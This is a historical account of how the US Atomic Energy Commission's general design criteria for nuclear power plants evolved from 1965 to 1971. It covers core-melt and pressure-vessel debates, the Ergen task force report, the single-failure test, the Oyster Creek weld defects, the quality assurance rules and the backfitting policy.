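The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) received 22 sets of comments between January and July 1966 and listed the senders in its 1967 staff paper on the revised criteria. Ten were from federal agencies or national laboratories, including one from the AEC's own director of operational safety and one from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme. Five were from reactor manufacturers, though not General Electric. PG&E was the only utility to write separately. Emerson Jones of the Mitchell Panel and the governor of New Jersey also sent comments, but no citizens' group did.

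Nobody objected to the idea of general criteria, and most thought the AEC should continue with them. The Atomic Industrial Forum rewrote the entire set, as it had done with the site criteria. Many suggestions were editorial, such as giving each criterion a title, grouping the criteria by plant system and removing repetition. Some people wanted to drop items that had more to do with running the plant than with public safety. Others wanted to apply the criteria to operating licences as well as construction permits.

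The commenters disagreed most clearly about how detailed the criteria should be. Some wanted the AEC to state only objectives, not how to meet them. Others asked for criteria that were less general and more comprehensive. The staff recorded both requests under the heading "Eliminate details", without saying who had made each one or how it would choose between them.

If the AEC specified the equipment, a company would know what to buy but might have trouble getting a better design approved. If the AEC gave only an objective, the company could choose its own design but wouldn't know whether it was good enough until the reviewers decided. One commenter suggested that the documents were not criteria and that the AEC should call them principles or fundamentals. Those names fit the earthquake criterion better than the one that required two cooling systems.

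One of Seaborg's assistants had predicted that the industry would find the draft "too restrictive and vague". But in July 1966 Clifford Beck told the commissioners that the industry had received the criteria well and that the staff were already using them informally to review applications. The draft demanded little, which helps explain the industry's mild response.

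## 1965–1967: larger reactors and the 70 proposed criteria

On 24 November 1965, two days after the AEC released its 27 draft criteria, the ACRS sent Seaborg a letter titled *Reactor Pressure Vessels*. It pointed out that companies designed their containments assuming that the steel vessel holding the core could not suddenly burst. Within a year the committee was also asking whether a containment would hold if the core melted. According to Walker, these two concerns were the main reason the staff were already rewriting the draft by the summer of 1966.

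### The pressure vessel

A burst reactor vessel would be worse than a broken pipe because the core could lose all its water at once, the emergency cooling system might have no intact vessel to fill, and pieces of steel might pierce the containment. Designers did not consider such a burst credible. They cited the care manufacturers took in building and inspecting the vessels, and the excellent record of large pressure vessels in other industries.

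C. Rogers McCullough, the former ACRS chairman, had explained in April 1965 why that record might not carry over to reactors. Ordinary vessels were safe partly because inspectors examined them regularly and owners repaired any flaws. Nobody had been doing this for reactor vessels, and researchers had only recently begun to study how radiation changes metal.

The ACRS took up the question that year while reviewing Dresden 2, a boiling water reactor that Commonwealth Edison wanted to build in rural Illinois, about forty miles from Chicago. It would produce 2,255 megawatts of heat, more than three times as much as the first Dresden reactor. David Okrent, a physicist on the committee, asked General Electric what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A company representative thought the containment could survive a partial break but not a complete one.

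The members disagreed about whether a complete break could happen. They approved the plant and sent the general letter on the same day. In the ACRS's *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1965), they asked for a second check of the vessel designer's stress calculations and a way to inspect the vessel periodically. In the general letter, they also asked that future designs cool the core even if the vessel had moved and ruptured, and keep fragments and radioactivity inside the plant. They thought this would become prudent as companies built more and larger reactors closer to cities.

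The committee was therefore willing to accept a risk in rural Illinois that it did not want near a large population. The staff rejected this distinction, telling the committee that if they required a safety feature for a city reactor, they would have to require it everywhere.

The AEC published the letter with a statement promising to keep judging each reactor "on a case-by-case basis". Manufacturers were angrier, and a spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made the vessels, believed the chance of a massive failure was now zero. The industry had too little experience with reactor vessels to support that claim. But critics had some reason to complain that the committee lacked confidence in engineering judgment, since the committee had recently told the staff to rely on such judgment at Bodega Bay.

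The request for better inspection was easier to meet. In August 1967 the staff published detailed criteria for building and testing vessels, to supplement the mechanical engineers' code of 1963. The AEC called the criteria guidelines, but it required applicants to explain how they would apply them. By July 1968 most ACRS members were satisfied that vessels had become more reliable, but they saw much less progress on protecting the public if a vessel burst.

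### A melted core and the containment

Reviewers had long accepted that a core might melt. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the AEC based its 1962 site rules partly on the assumption that the containment would hold if a core melted. The standard calculation modeled the escaping radioactivity but not the molten fuel.

That omission mattered more as reactors grew, because decay heat rises in proportion to a reactor's power. If decay heat just after shutdown is 7 percent of full power, the first Indian Point reactor, with a heat output of 585 megawatts, would produce about 41 megawatts. The second, at 2,758 megawatts, would produce about 193. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containments in proportion, so there was less space per megawatt to absorb the heat and pressure.

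If the emergency cooling failed, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and melt through it. It could then melt through the concrete floor into the ground, a possibility engineers called the "China syndrome". It might also break the containment sooner, by causing a steam explosion when it touched water or by releasing gases that exploded.

Reviewers had treated emergency cooling and containment as separate protections, but a cooling failure could now cause the containment to fail too. Suppose cooling fails in one loss-of-coolant accident in 100. If containment independently fails in one in 100, both fail in one accident in 10,000. If a cooling failure always breaches the containment, both fail in one accident in 100. Nobody knew the real figures, but whatever they were, the AEC had to put more effort into preventing a core melt if a melt might breach the containment.

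*Minutes of Indian Point 2 Subcommittee Meeting* (Gaske, 1966) records a discussion on 23 June between ACRS members, the staff, Consolidated Edison and Westinghouse, which was designing the plant. Boyd, a staff member, acknowledged that his colleagues' position was inconsistent. They assumed that the core would melt when they estimated the release of fission products and the metal-water reaction, but not when they considered what the molten fuel might do.

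Westinghouse presented a timetable for a complete melt without emergency cooling. Water would blow out of the broken system within 12 seconds, and the core would begin to melt after 145 seconds. The bottom of the vessel would be dry after 575 seconds, and the fuel would melt through it after 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes.

Westinghouse's engineers expected that if 60 percent of the core melted while the bottom of the vessel stood in water, enough heat would pass through the steel to keep the vessel intact and the fuel inside it. They had no experiments to support this. Someone at the meeting suggested that Westinghouse publish a report on melt-through as a general problem, not one about a particular reactor.

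Earlier that month the staff had told Consolidated Edison and Commonwealth Edison, which was applying to build a third reactor at Dresden, that nobody was asking them for written information about a core melt. Commonwealth Edison said it would submit none, but Consolidated Edison chose to provide some. The reviewers could still question both companies in person, but anyone relying on the applications would have learned less about a core melt at Dresden 3 than at Consolidated Edison's reactor.

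### Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

ACRS member Theos Thompson had expected Dresden 3 to be "very easy" because its design was the same as Dresden 2's. But in June 1966, members asked how the plant would cope with a melted core, and neither Commonwealth Edison nor General Electric had a satisfactory answer. The committee delayed its decisions on Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 until August.

General Electric offered better ways to prevent a core melt. According to the ACRS's *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1966), the reactor would have a high-pressure injection system, a system for flooding the vessel quickly once the pressure dropped, two core sprays, and a supply of river water. The company promised equivalent changes at Dresden 2, which it was already building. The committee thought the combination would probably prevent a melt, but it was concerned that the systems might fail together.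 It therefore asked the company to make a pipe break less likely too, with better inspection and leak detection throughout the cooling system.

Indian Point 2 was a harder case, since far more people lived near it. The ACRS's *Report on Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit No. 2* (1966) called it the largest reactor yet considered for a licence and asked for more flow from the emergency cooling systems. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled steel tank, lined with heat-resistant material, under the vessel to catch molten fuel. The company treated this "core catcher" as a backup and could not show that it would work.

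The plant would have concrete shielding around the vessel to protect the containment from flying pieces. At the June meeting, Westinghouse had described a possible break all the way round the vessel, just below the flange where its head was bolted on. The upper part and the core would rise about 137 feet, stopping about 21 feet below the top of the containment, unless they hit the crane first. A consultant to the staff calculated that if all the head bolts failed at once, the head would go through the roof. Westinghouse considered that incredible. The committee favoured such shielding for large reactors in fairly populous areas, so it had begun to apply its November letter to an actual plant.

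Case-by-case review worked quickly here, and a general rule would have taken much longer. Within about two months of raising the question, the ACRS had obtained more emergency cooling at Dresden 3 and a promise to improve a reactor already under construction. Case-by-case review was less helpful for older plants, some of which had "virtually no" emergency cooling. The staff advised the owners of these plants to make it a top priority to analyse whether their emergency cooling was adequate, but did not require them to improve it.

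The committee also wanted to review the emergency cooling designs before the companies irrevocably committed to building them. This was a practical response to Justice Douglas's worry about money already spent, but it depended on the companies sending the information in time. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave Consolidated Edison its construction permit on 14 October 1966. The company filed its answers in April 1967 and discussed them with the AEC in July. The AEC then told the company that its report was "not responsive" to the committee's recommendations in many areas, although its analysis of emergency cooling was more complete than any yet available for another pressurised water reactor.

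### The letter the committee withheld

As with Dresden 2, the committee planned to approve the two plants and send the AEC a general letter. Three members had drafted the letter by mid-August 1966. They called for more reliable emergency cooling, and for designs that would protect the public if that cooling failed and the core melted. They wanted both to be highly developed within two years.

This time the committee showed the draft letter to Harold Price before sending it. On 8 September the commissioners asked the members to hold it back. They worried that the public would misunderstand it, and Indian Point 2 had already attracted some opposition. Seaborg feared that the letter could harm the industry and offered to set up a task force to study the problem first. Some ACRS members objected that they had agreed to approve the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but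 the committee gave in.

The commissioners had a technical argument as well as a political one. The staff thought a core melt with no emergency cooling was very unlikely and best addressed by making the cooling more reliable. They also saw little need for extra protection at city sites, since they did not intend to approve any soon. But withholding the letter kept a serious disagreement from the public just before the AEC issued the Indian Point permit. A careful reader of the committee's two published reports could have learned that the core might melt, but not that the melt might breach the containment.

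The ACRS raised the subject more quietly in its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program*, a letter of 12 October 1966. Its list began with research on how large masses of molten fuel behave in contact with water and steam. Further down, the members noted that important accidents usually had no standard methods of calculation, so applicants used different methods and assumptions. They suggested giving every applicant the same reference problems to solve, which would help reviewers judge how conservative each method was. Otherwise, two companies could both call their emergency cooling calculations conservative and mean different things.

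A week before that letter, part of the core had melted at the Fermi reactor. Two pieces of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium to two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies. The company had installed the pieces to separate and disperse molten fuel in an accident, but had not shown them on its construction drawings. Harvey Brooks of the ACRS had warned about this kind of surprise in 1956. The release of radioactivity was limited, and the accident had little influence on reviews of water-cooled reactors, whose designs were very different.

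### The published criteria

The staff finished a new set of 70 criteria while the task force was still working, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published it for comment in July 1967. The AEC divided the criteria into nine groups and placed each criterion in Category A or Category B. Category A covered subjects on which, in the staff's experience, applicants needed to give more definite information before they could get a construction permit.

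| Group | Criteria | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Overall plant requirements | 1–5 | 5 | 0 |
| Barriers against fission products | 6–10 | 3 | 2 |
| Nuclear and radiation controls | 11–18 | 0 | 8 |
| Reliability and testing of protection systems | 19–26 | 0 | 8 |
| Control of the chain reaction | 27–32 | 4 | 2 |
| Pressurised cooling system | 33–36 | 4 | 0 |
| Engineered safety features | 37–65 | 29 | 0 |
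| Fuel and waste storage | 66–69 | 0 | 4 |
| Releases during operation | 70 | 0 | 1 |

The categories partly addressed the dispute over Oyster Creek. A company could now see that it needed to settle more of its emergency cooling design than that of its control room before construction, but the AEC still did not tell it how much more.

Some of the older criteria had also become more precise. The May 1965 draft required plants to withstand the worst earthquakes and floods "anticipated" at the site. Under the new criterion 2, designers had to consider the most severe events on record for the site and the surrounding area, and add a margin for uncertainty in the records. At Bodega Head, this would have given both sides the 1906 earthquake as a starting point, though they could still have argued about the margin.

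The largest change was in emergency cooling. The May 1965 draft had called for cooling mainly to protect the containment. Criterion 44 required at least two systems for the core itself, preferably of different designs, each capable of "abundant" cooling. The two systems could not share pumps or other active parts. They had to work for every size of pipe break, up to complete rupture of the largest pipe, and limit the reaction between water and the metal cladding to "negligible amounts". Designers had to evaluate them "conservatively" where there was uncertainty.

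A reviewer could count the systems and look for shared pumps, but had no figure for how much water counted as abundant or how much reaction counted as negligible. The criteria required companies to provide ways to test pumps, valves and the flow of water to a point near the core. These tests could show that the equipment ran, but not that it would cool a core after an accident. The AEC did not expect to test that in a working reactor until 1971.

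Several of the criteria followed closely from what the ACRS had recently asked of individual plants:

| Protection in the 1966 reviews | Plant | Criterion in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Several emergency cooling systems of different kinds | Dresden 3 | 44: at least two, preferably of different designs |
| Leak detection and inspection of the whole cooling system | Both | 16 and 36 |
| Limits on sudden power increases, so that they cannot rupture the cooling system or disrupt the core and impair emergency cooling | Indian Point 2 | 32: nearly the same wording |
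| Shielding in case the pressure vessel breaks | Indian Point 2 | 40: protection from missiles, with no mention of the vessel |
| A cooled tank to catch molten fuel | Indian Point 2 | None |

The staff mostly turned measures for preventing a core melt into general criteria. They left out the core catcher, which nobody had shown would work. Criterion 9 required the pressure vessel to have an "exceedingly low probability of gross rupture", but the minimum accident that engineered safety features had to handle was still a broken pipe. The ACRS had recommended in 1965 that designers provide cooling after a vessel rupture, but the criteria did not require it.

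The committee's wish to treat populous areas differently survived only in Criterion 70, which allowed the AEC to require lower accident doses than the site rules suggested where a release could affect a very large city. As in 1962, the AEC gave no figure.

### Comments on the draft

The ACRS had commented on a draft of these criteria on 14 March 1967. According to the NRC's *ACRS 1967 Letter Reports*, a list of the committee's letters, the committee also reported that day on Browns Ferry, a plant planned for Alabama. By mid-July it had reported on nine power plants that year, so its members could compare the staff's proposed criteria with the plants they were approving.

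The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards attached its comments on the draft criteria to a letter to Price, and the staff accepted many of its suggestions. The committee wanted more on fire, records of how parts were made, and equipment shared between reactors, and each subject had its own criterion by July. The demand for "abundant" emergency cooling also came from the committee's comments. The criteria had different numbers in the draft, but most are easy to match with the published ones.

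Other comments were about criteria that reviewers might not be applying. The committee asked "Do we enforce this on GE?" beside a draft criterion on systems for stopping the chain reaction. General Electric's reactors had control rods and a backup system that could put a neutron-absorbing liquid into the core. The committee called the liquid system "nominal only" and asked when shutdown systems had to be "sufficiently fast".

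In July this became criterion 28, which required at least two systems that could each, on its own, shut down a hot reactor fast enough to keep fuel damage within acceptable limits. If the committee was right about the liquid system, General Electric's reactors had only one such system. The AEC had nevertheless approved several of these reactors, and it told the public that the 70 criteria added no new requirements.

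Criterion 28 may have been a new requirement for General Electric, or reviewers may have been accepting less than it called for. The AEC could also have allowed an exception, since a company could justify a departure from the criteria. An outsider reading the criterion could not have known which explanation applied to the reactors at Dresden, and might reasonably have assumed that those reactors had two fast ways to shut down.

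The committee was more direct about another draft criterion, writing "We do not now enforce this" for certain control rod accidents. A rod might drop out of the core in a General Electric reactor, or high pressure might eject one in a pressurised water reactor, and either would suddenly increase the power. The committee asked whether these accidents counted as malfunctions, which the control systems were supposed to handle without too much fuel damage.

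The corresponding published criterion, number 31, gave the unplanned withdrawal of a control rod as an example of a malfunction, and the staff added "(not ejection)" after it. Criterion 33 required the pressurised cooling system to survive the energy released by a dropped or ejected rod. This distinction was sensible, because a fairly likely fault should not damage much fuel, while in a rarer accident it may be enough to keep the cooling system intact. But the staff made criterion 31 match practice by narrowing it, and they still did not specify there whether a dropped rod was a malfunction.

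These comments show that reviewers could agree on a generally worded criterion without having applied it to every manufacturer. But they address only two criteria, one of the comments is only a question, and they don't prove that the plants were unsafe. Stephen Hanauer, an ACRS member, called the criteria "pious platitudes" that would not improve safety much, though he saw no great harm in publishing them.

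### The containment criterion

The committee most wanted containment that would prevent a large release of radioactivity even if the emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant. According to Walker, it had strongly promoted a criterion in an early draft that required this protection, but the committee did not get it. No existing design could be relied on to prevent such a release once the core had melted.

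The final version, criterion 49, was weaker. The containment had to withstand the "largest credible energy release" after a loss of coolant, with a considerable margin for metal-water or other chemical reactions that might follow "failure of emergency core cooling systems".

A containment could meet this requirement and still not survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. Its designer could allow for extra heat and pressure from chemical reactions but have no way to stop molten fuel from going through the floor. The word "credible" also left room to exclude the worst releases.

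The committee contributed to this compromise by suggesting nearly the same wording in its March comments, though it wrote "improper function" of the emergency cooling and the published version says "failure". Its members could no longer get the full criterion and were probably trying to keep some of its protection. The AEC could hardly have enforced the stronger version without halting approvals or exempting every applicant, but it could have stated openly that it did not expect existing containments to survive every core melt.

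### The Ergen report

The task force said something close to that in October 1967, three months after the AEC published the criteria. William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former ACRS member, chaired the group. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. The AEC had asked for a report in about two months, but the group took a year.

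The members found that existing containments might not hold if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted. The molten fuel might get through them within a few hours or a few days. Walker calls this the first official public acknowledgement that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach containment.

But the task force also concluded from small laboratory experiments that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent a melt. It recommended more research and wanted companies to build the cooling system's pipes, pumps and valves to standards as high as those for the pressure vessel. It proposed only a small effort on designs that could cope with a melt.

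Ergen had warned the ACRS in December 1966 that his group might be too optimistic because of its membership. He and a minority of the members later felt that many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered writing a dissent but decided against it when the others agreed to some changes. The finding about containment is more convincing than the reassurance about cooling, because the industry members accepted it despite strong reasons to resist it.

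The staff agreed with most of the report but thought the test data on emergency cooling "fall short". The ACRS was more critical, and in February 1968 it told Seaborg that it was disappointed to find so little in it about new designs. The AEC published the report without drawing attention to it and gave no hint of the findings in its press release.

General Electric hoped that better accident prevention would let it save money on other safety equipment. James Young, who had served on the Mitchell Panel, suggested to Seaborg that improved emergency cooling might justify "compensating adjustments" in equipment meant to limit an accident's effects. Clifford Beck disagreed, telling the commissioners that plants needed both kinds of protection until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

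The task force also gave little attention to the reaction between steam and the fuel's zirconium cladding, which bore directly on criterion 44. It concluded that fuel would not melt below about 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit, the cladding's melting point. But the reaction can happen at much lower temperatures, and it makes the metal brittle. If the cladding then shattered, the core could collapse into a shape that water could not cool. To prevent that, reviewers would need to know how hot the cladding could safely get and how much of it could react. Criterion 44 gave no temperature and required only that the reaction be "negligible".

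## 1967–1971: from proposed guidance to minimum requirements

The AEC gave the public 60 days to comment on the 70 criteria it published in July 1967. A later staff paper, included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, lists 21 replies. Six came from reactor manufacturers, this time including General Electric, six came from utilities, and none came from citizens' groups.

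The staff paper calls the reaction generally favourable, while Walker describes it as less favourable than the response to the 1965 draft. Both descriptions are fair. Nobody objected to having criteria, but the Atomic Industrial Forum and Westinghouse each wanted to change 68 of the 70, and Commonwealth Edison wanted to change 66.

Most of the complaints were about vague words. Atomics International (1967), a manufacturer that worked on sodium-cooled reactors, listed more than a dozen, including "abundant", "negligible" and "considerable margin". It asked the AEC to define them in numbers, though it admitted this would be very difficult. The AEC staff replied that they had chosen such words on purpose, because precise ones could restrict engineering judgment.

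The companies sometimes objected to precise requirements, however. Steel turns brittle below a certain temperature. The 1967 criterion on brittle fracture required steel in the pressurised cooling system to stay at least 120°F above that temperature if designers expected it to absorb a sudden release of energy by bending permanently, or 60°F above if they expected it to spring back. Commenters called this too specific and wanted the criterion deleted. The staff replaced these figures, and a 30°F margin for containment steel, with "sufficient margin". The main manufacturers then recommended keeping the criterion.

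An engineer can reasonably want "abundant" defined and still think 120°F is the wrong number. But a reviewer could have checked a design against the old margins with a calculation, while under the new wording the company and the reviewer first had to agree on what was sufficient.

Some of the objections improved the criteria. Criterion 8 had said that a reactor's overall power coefficient must not be positive, meaning that a rise in power must not cause a further rise. Atomics International pointed out that in a sodium-cooled graphite reactor the immediate effect is strongly negative, while a positive effect builds up slowly enough to control. In the 1971 version the staff required only that the immediate effects tend to counteract a rapid increase, which is the protection that matters most in a sudden accident.

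### Five changes side by side

The staff paper records the main comments and how the staff dealt with them. The table compares five of the 1967 criteria with the final text in the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*.

| Subject | 1967 text | Comment | 1971 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | 44: at least two systems, preferably of different designs | Two independent systems are unnecessary | 35: one system with "suitable redundancy" that still works after a single failure |
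| Off-site power | 39: must be able to run safety equipment on its own, even if one active part fails | Impractical; remove off-site power altogether | 17: two independent transmission lines, which may share a right of way |
| Brittle fracture | 35: steel at least 60°F or 120°F above its brittle temperature | Too specific | 31: "sufficient margin" |
| Control room | 11: normal radiation limits apply even in an accident; operators can shut down the reactor if they lose access to the room | Might require a second control room; normal limits don't apply to accidents | 19: at most 5 rem over the whole accident; shutdown equipment outside the room |
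| Fast shutdown | 28: two systems, each fast enough to prevent unacceptable fuel damage | Might require two fast systems | 26: two systems, only one of which has to be fast |

The fast shutdown change resolved the ACRS's earlier question about General Electric's reactors by allowing a plant with fast control rods and a slower liquid system to comply. The staff also changed the exception "(not ejection)" to "(not ejection or dropout)", so a dropped control rod would not count as an ordinary malfunction. In both cases they fitted the criteria to the reactors the AEC was already approving. The changes gave outsiders a more accurate description of those reactors but did not make the reactors safer.

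The off-site power criterion was a compromise. If a plant's own generators failed, it would need electricity from the grid to run its safety equipment. Atomics International argued that the requirement was unnecessary because every plant had to have adequate power of its own. The staff kept the requirement but thought one transmission line was enough. The ACRS wanted two lines and got them after a long review. The industry won the right to run both on the same towers, so a single storm could still bring them down.

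One manufacturer, supported by several utilities, gave the staff a presentation on the control room, and the staff noted that the new wording agreed with the industry's position. The staff discussed the power criterion with a subcommittee of electrical engineers and emergency cooling with a subcommittee from the American Nuclear Society. These participants understood the equipment, and the ACRS reviewed the results, but the meetings described in the paper included nobody who might have wanted stricter criteria for other reasons.

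### One cooling system instead of two

There was a reasonable argument for dropping the requirement for a second emergency cooling system. The core must still get water if any one part fails, whether the company calls its pumps and pipes one system or two. The AEC explained that a "system" could consist of several subsystems, each able to do the whole job.

But the 1971 criterion on emergency cooling left out the 1967 preference for two systems of different designs, which are less likely to share a flaw. The ACRS had worried about emergency cooling systems failing together when it reviewed Dresden 3, and a second pump identical to the first does little to prevent that. The staff also dropped the requirement to evaluate the system "conservatively", which was still in their 1970 draft. They kept "abundant" and "negligible" without defining either.

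The containment criterion also became weaker. The 1967 version required designers to leave a margin for chemical reactions after a "failure" of emergency cooling. A commenter objected that it was inconsistent to design the containment for failed cooling, because the containment needed the cooling to survive. The staff changed "failure" to "degraded" functioning. The objection was technically sound for existing plants, but the containment's dependence on cooling was also why the ACRS had wanted better containment.

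The clause that let the AEC require lower accident doses near very large cities disappeared as well.

### The single-failure test

The new criteria relied heavily on the idea of a single failure, which the AEC defined in 1971 as an event that stops a component from doing its safety job. An event that disables several components still counts as a single failure. A system meets the standard if it still works after any one component fails, whether active or passive. Active components, such as pumps and valves, have to move or switch to do their job, while passive ones, such as pipes, do not.

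Suppose a company proposes two identical pumps, A and B, each able to cool the core alone. Both send water through the same motor-operated valve and then a single pipe. A reviewer could check the design like this:

1. **Pump A doesn't start.** Pump B supplies enough water, so the system survives this failure.
2. **The valve sticks shut.** Both pumps run, but no water reaches the core. The design fails the test, so the company adds a second valve beside the first, on its own branch of the pipe.
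3. **The switchboard that supplies both pumps burns out.** Two pumps have stopped, but because of one event. The design fails again, and the company gives each pump its own power supply.
4. **The shared pipe splits.** The design seems to fail once more, because a pipe is a passive component. But in a footnote the Atomic Energy Commission explained that it was still working out when a passive failure in a fluid system should count.

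Under the staff's 1970 draft, the company could have ignored a failure of the pipe if it justified the design in another way, for example by showing that the pipe was unusually strong and easy to inspect. The final version did not settle whether this was allowed, so the company might or might not need a second pipe.

The test is useful because a reviewer can work through a drawing part by part without knowing how often anything breaks. For the same reason, it doesn't measure reliability. A pair of pumps passes whether each pump fails one time in ten or one time in 1,000, but if the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in 100 in the first case and one time in a million in the second.

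The test also doesn't deal well with a hidden flaw that both pumps share. For example, a manufacturer might have fitted both with the same weak bearing, causing them to fail within minutes of each other. A strict reviewer could treat the manufacturing mistake as the single event, but the AEC had not worked out how far designers should look for such causes.

### The rule of February 1971

The AEC signed the rule on 10 February 1971 and published it in the Federal Register on 20 February. It took effect 90 days later, on 21 May. The rule contained 55 criteria in six groups. Their numbers run up to 64, with gaps, because each group after the first begins at a multiple of ten.

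The staff paper had proposed another 60 days of public comment before adoption. The AEC instead adopted the criteria and asked for comments within 45 days of publication. The revised text was already a rule when outsiders could first read it, although the AEC expected to revise it further. The AEC published more changes to Part 50 on 7 July (Federal Register, 1971).

In 1967 the criteria were guidance for every type of power reactor. The most important change in 1971 was to make them minimum requirements for water-cooled plants like those the AEC had already approved, while keeping them as guidance for other types. Atomics International had asked for a similar limit in 1967. It feared "ritualistic adherence by reviewers" to criteria written for other companies' reactors, and thought opponents might misuse them at hearings.

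Although the criteria were now minimum requirements, a company with a water-cooled plant could still argue that a particular criterion was unnecessary or inappropriate. In 1967 the AEC had written that departures "should be justified", but in 1971 it wrote that they "must be identified and justified", so a company could no longer leave it to the reviewers to notice an omission. Meeting all 55 criteria did not guarantee approval, because the AEC could ask for more at an unusual site or for an advanced design.

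The AEC defined four terms, including "single failure" and "loss of coolant accidents". Another was "anticipated operational occurrences", events that designers should expect at least once in a plant's life, such as losing all off-site power. The definitions made several criteria easier to apply, but they did not quantify the words Atomics International had complained about.

The staff also removed Categories A and B, which had shown where applicants needed to provide more information before construction. They explained that a December 1968 amendment on the contents of applications now covered this.

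The Atomic Energy Commission was frank about what it had left out. It listed four matters that needed more work:

- when a designer has to allow for the failure of a pipe or other passive component in a fluid system
- how many backups a fluid system needs, and how different they should be from each other
- what types, sizes and orientations of breaks to assume in the reactor's cooling system
- how to prevent a common cause from disabling several backups at once in the systems that detect trouble and control the chain reaction

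The first three affect emergency cooling, which had worried reviewers since 1966. The AEC explained that requirements on these matters were not yet "sufficiently developed and uniformly applied in the licensing process". The AEC was sensible not to turn half-developed ideas into binding rules. But by its own account, reviewers as late as 1971 were not treating every applicant alike on some central safety questions. Applicants still had to satisfy reviewers on all four matters without a written standard.

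The final criteria also omitted sabotage. Criterion 5 of the 1970 draft would have required companies to protect important equipment physically, to minimise the chance and effects of industrial sabotage. According to Walker, industry officials objected that "no one really knows what is necessary for an adequate design against sabotage", and the staff removed the criterion. The AEC said it was still considering whether to write one.

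The objection was probably true, but it would have applied to other subjects too, such as emergency cooling. Nobody knew exactly how much cooling was necessary, but the AEC kept that criterion general, and it could have done the same here.

In November 1970 the AEC began publishing "safety guides" on questions where it had too little data or experience to write standards. It soon had one on sabotage and another on the assumptions for estimating the radiation released by a loss-of-coolant accident. The guides did not have the force of regulations, but an applicant who ignored them could expect questions. By 1971 companies were therefore getting much more written guidance, only some of it binding.

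### The cracks at Oyster Creek

A company could meet every design criterion on paper and still build a bad plant. On 29 September 1967, workers testing the reactor pressure vessel at Oyster Creek with water noticed a leak. Inspectors traced it to the stub tubes, short steel tubes attached to the vessel that hold the housings for the control rod drives. Of the 137 tubes, 123 were cracked, and the welds between the tubes and the housings were defective on all 137.

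Walker attributes the bad welds to sloppy workmanship. The cause of the cracks was less certain but was probably something corrosive. Neither fault was likely to have caused a serious accident, and the walls of the vessel were sound. The more worrying question was how so many bad welds had passed inspection. Richard Doan, by then assistant director of regulation, thought the inspection of the welds, if there had been any, had been "completely ineffective".

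The AEC's own inspectors could not have watched every weld. Early in 1967 its Division of Compliance had 26 reactor specialists to cover the country, and they mostly made spot checks. In May 1968 the utility reported more bad welds, and some missing ones, elsewhere in the reactor. Then, in February 1969, a New Jersey pipe manufacturer that had not supplied the plant told the AEC that the plant had substandard pipes and second-hand valves falsely certified as new. The inspectors found that many of the allegations were true.

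General Electric and the utility objected to more testing because the parts had already passed their earlier tests. The commissioners voted unanimously to require the tests before the plant could run at full power. General Electric took three weeks to test the pipes with ultrasound and replace every suspect valve. The plant received its operating licence on 1 August 1969, more than a year after the utility had hoped to start it.

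The AEC had seen similar problems elsewhere. *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B, and Its Impact on Nuclear Power Plant* (1993), by the consulting firm CER Corporation, describes an AEC report from late 1966 on ten small demonstration reactors. Manufacturers had often shipped heat exchangers with defective welds, leaky tubes and dirt inside. At an AEC test reactor in Idaho, the valves and heat exchangers were so poor that Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, told Congress that the vendor's inspectors "must have been blind".

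When the AEC first licensed power reactors in 1956, the rules did not require companies to have a quality assurance programme. The staff knew by the late 1960s that they needed criteria for such programmes, but made little progress until the trouble at Oyster Creek. In May 1968 they started what they called a crash programme to write the criteria.

Licensing boards had themselves begun to press applicants on quality control. In October 1968 the board for the Zion plant postponed its decision until Commonwealth Edison explained its quality control more fully. The company was an experienced nuclear operator, but the board was not convinced that it appreciated the need for well-defined inspection and testing.

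### The quality assurance criteria

The staff drew on the experience of the Defense Department and the space agency. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50* (1969) defined quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions needed to give adequate confidence that equipment would work in service. It covered everything from design and purchasing to repairs and refuelling.

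The company applying for the licence could delegate work on the programme to a manufacturer or contractor, but it remained responsible for the result. The people who checked a job had to be independent of the people who did it, and have enough authority to identify problems and get them fixed. Companies also had to write down their procedures, keep records and check what they bought. Checking purchases might have caught the used valves at Oyster Creek before anyone installed them.

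Like the design criteria, these set out what a company had to do and left it to decide how. Some companies found them too broad to mean much, and others too restrictive. But an inspector could do more with them than with a phrase like "sufficient margin". He could ask who had inspected a particular weld, whether that person was independent of the welder, and where the record was. He still depended on honest records, and the records for the valves had not been honest.

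The staff started using the criteria before they were final and told the commissioners that the checks had already uncovered some substandard pipes and valves at construction sites. The AEC added the criteria to its regulations as Appendix B of Part 50 in the summer of 1970 (Walker gives July, and CER Corporation gives June). Its officials did not think the problem was solved, and Shaw had said the year before, "We have a long way to go."

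### Changing plants already approved

As safety equipment improved, regulators had to decide what to do about plants that already had permits. In April 1968 General Electric executives complained to the commissioners that changes required after approval, which engineers called backfitting, had cost the company $40 million at six plants. About $10 million of that was for emergency cooling and other equipment at Oyster Creek.

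The staff had been deciding on backfits plant by plant, weighing the gain in safety against the difficulty of the change. Harold Price wanted to write the policy down, partly to reassure the industry. He proposed that the AEC require a backfit only if it would provide "appreciable" additional protection. After public comment, the commissioners raised the test to "substantial", and the AEC adopted the rule in March 1970.

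The staff had to show that a change met the test, and a company that disagreed could appeal to a licensing board. A company that wanted to change its own safety equipment had to show that the change would have no significant adverse effect.

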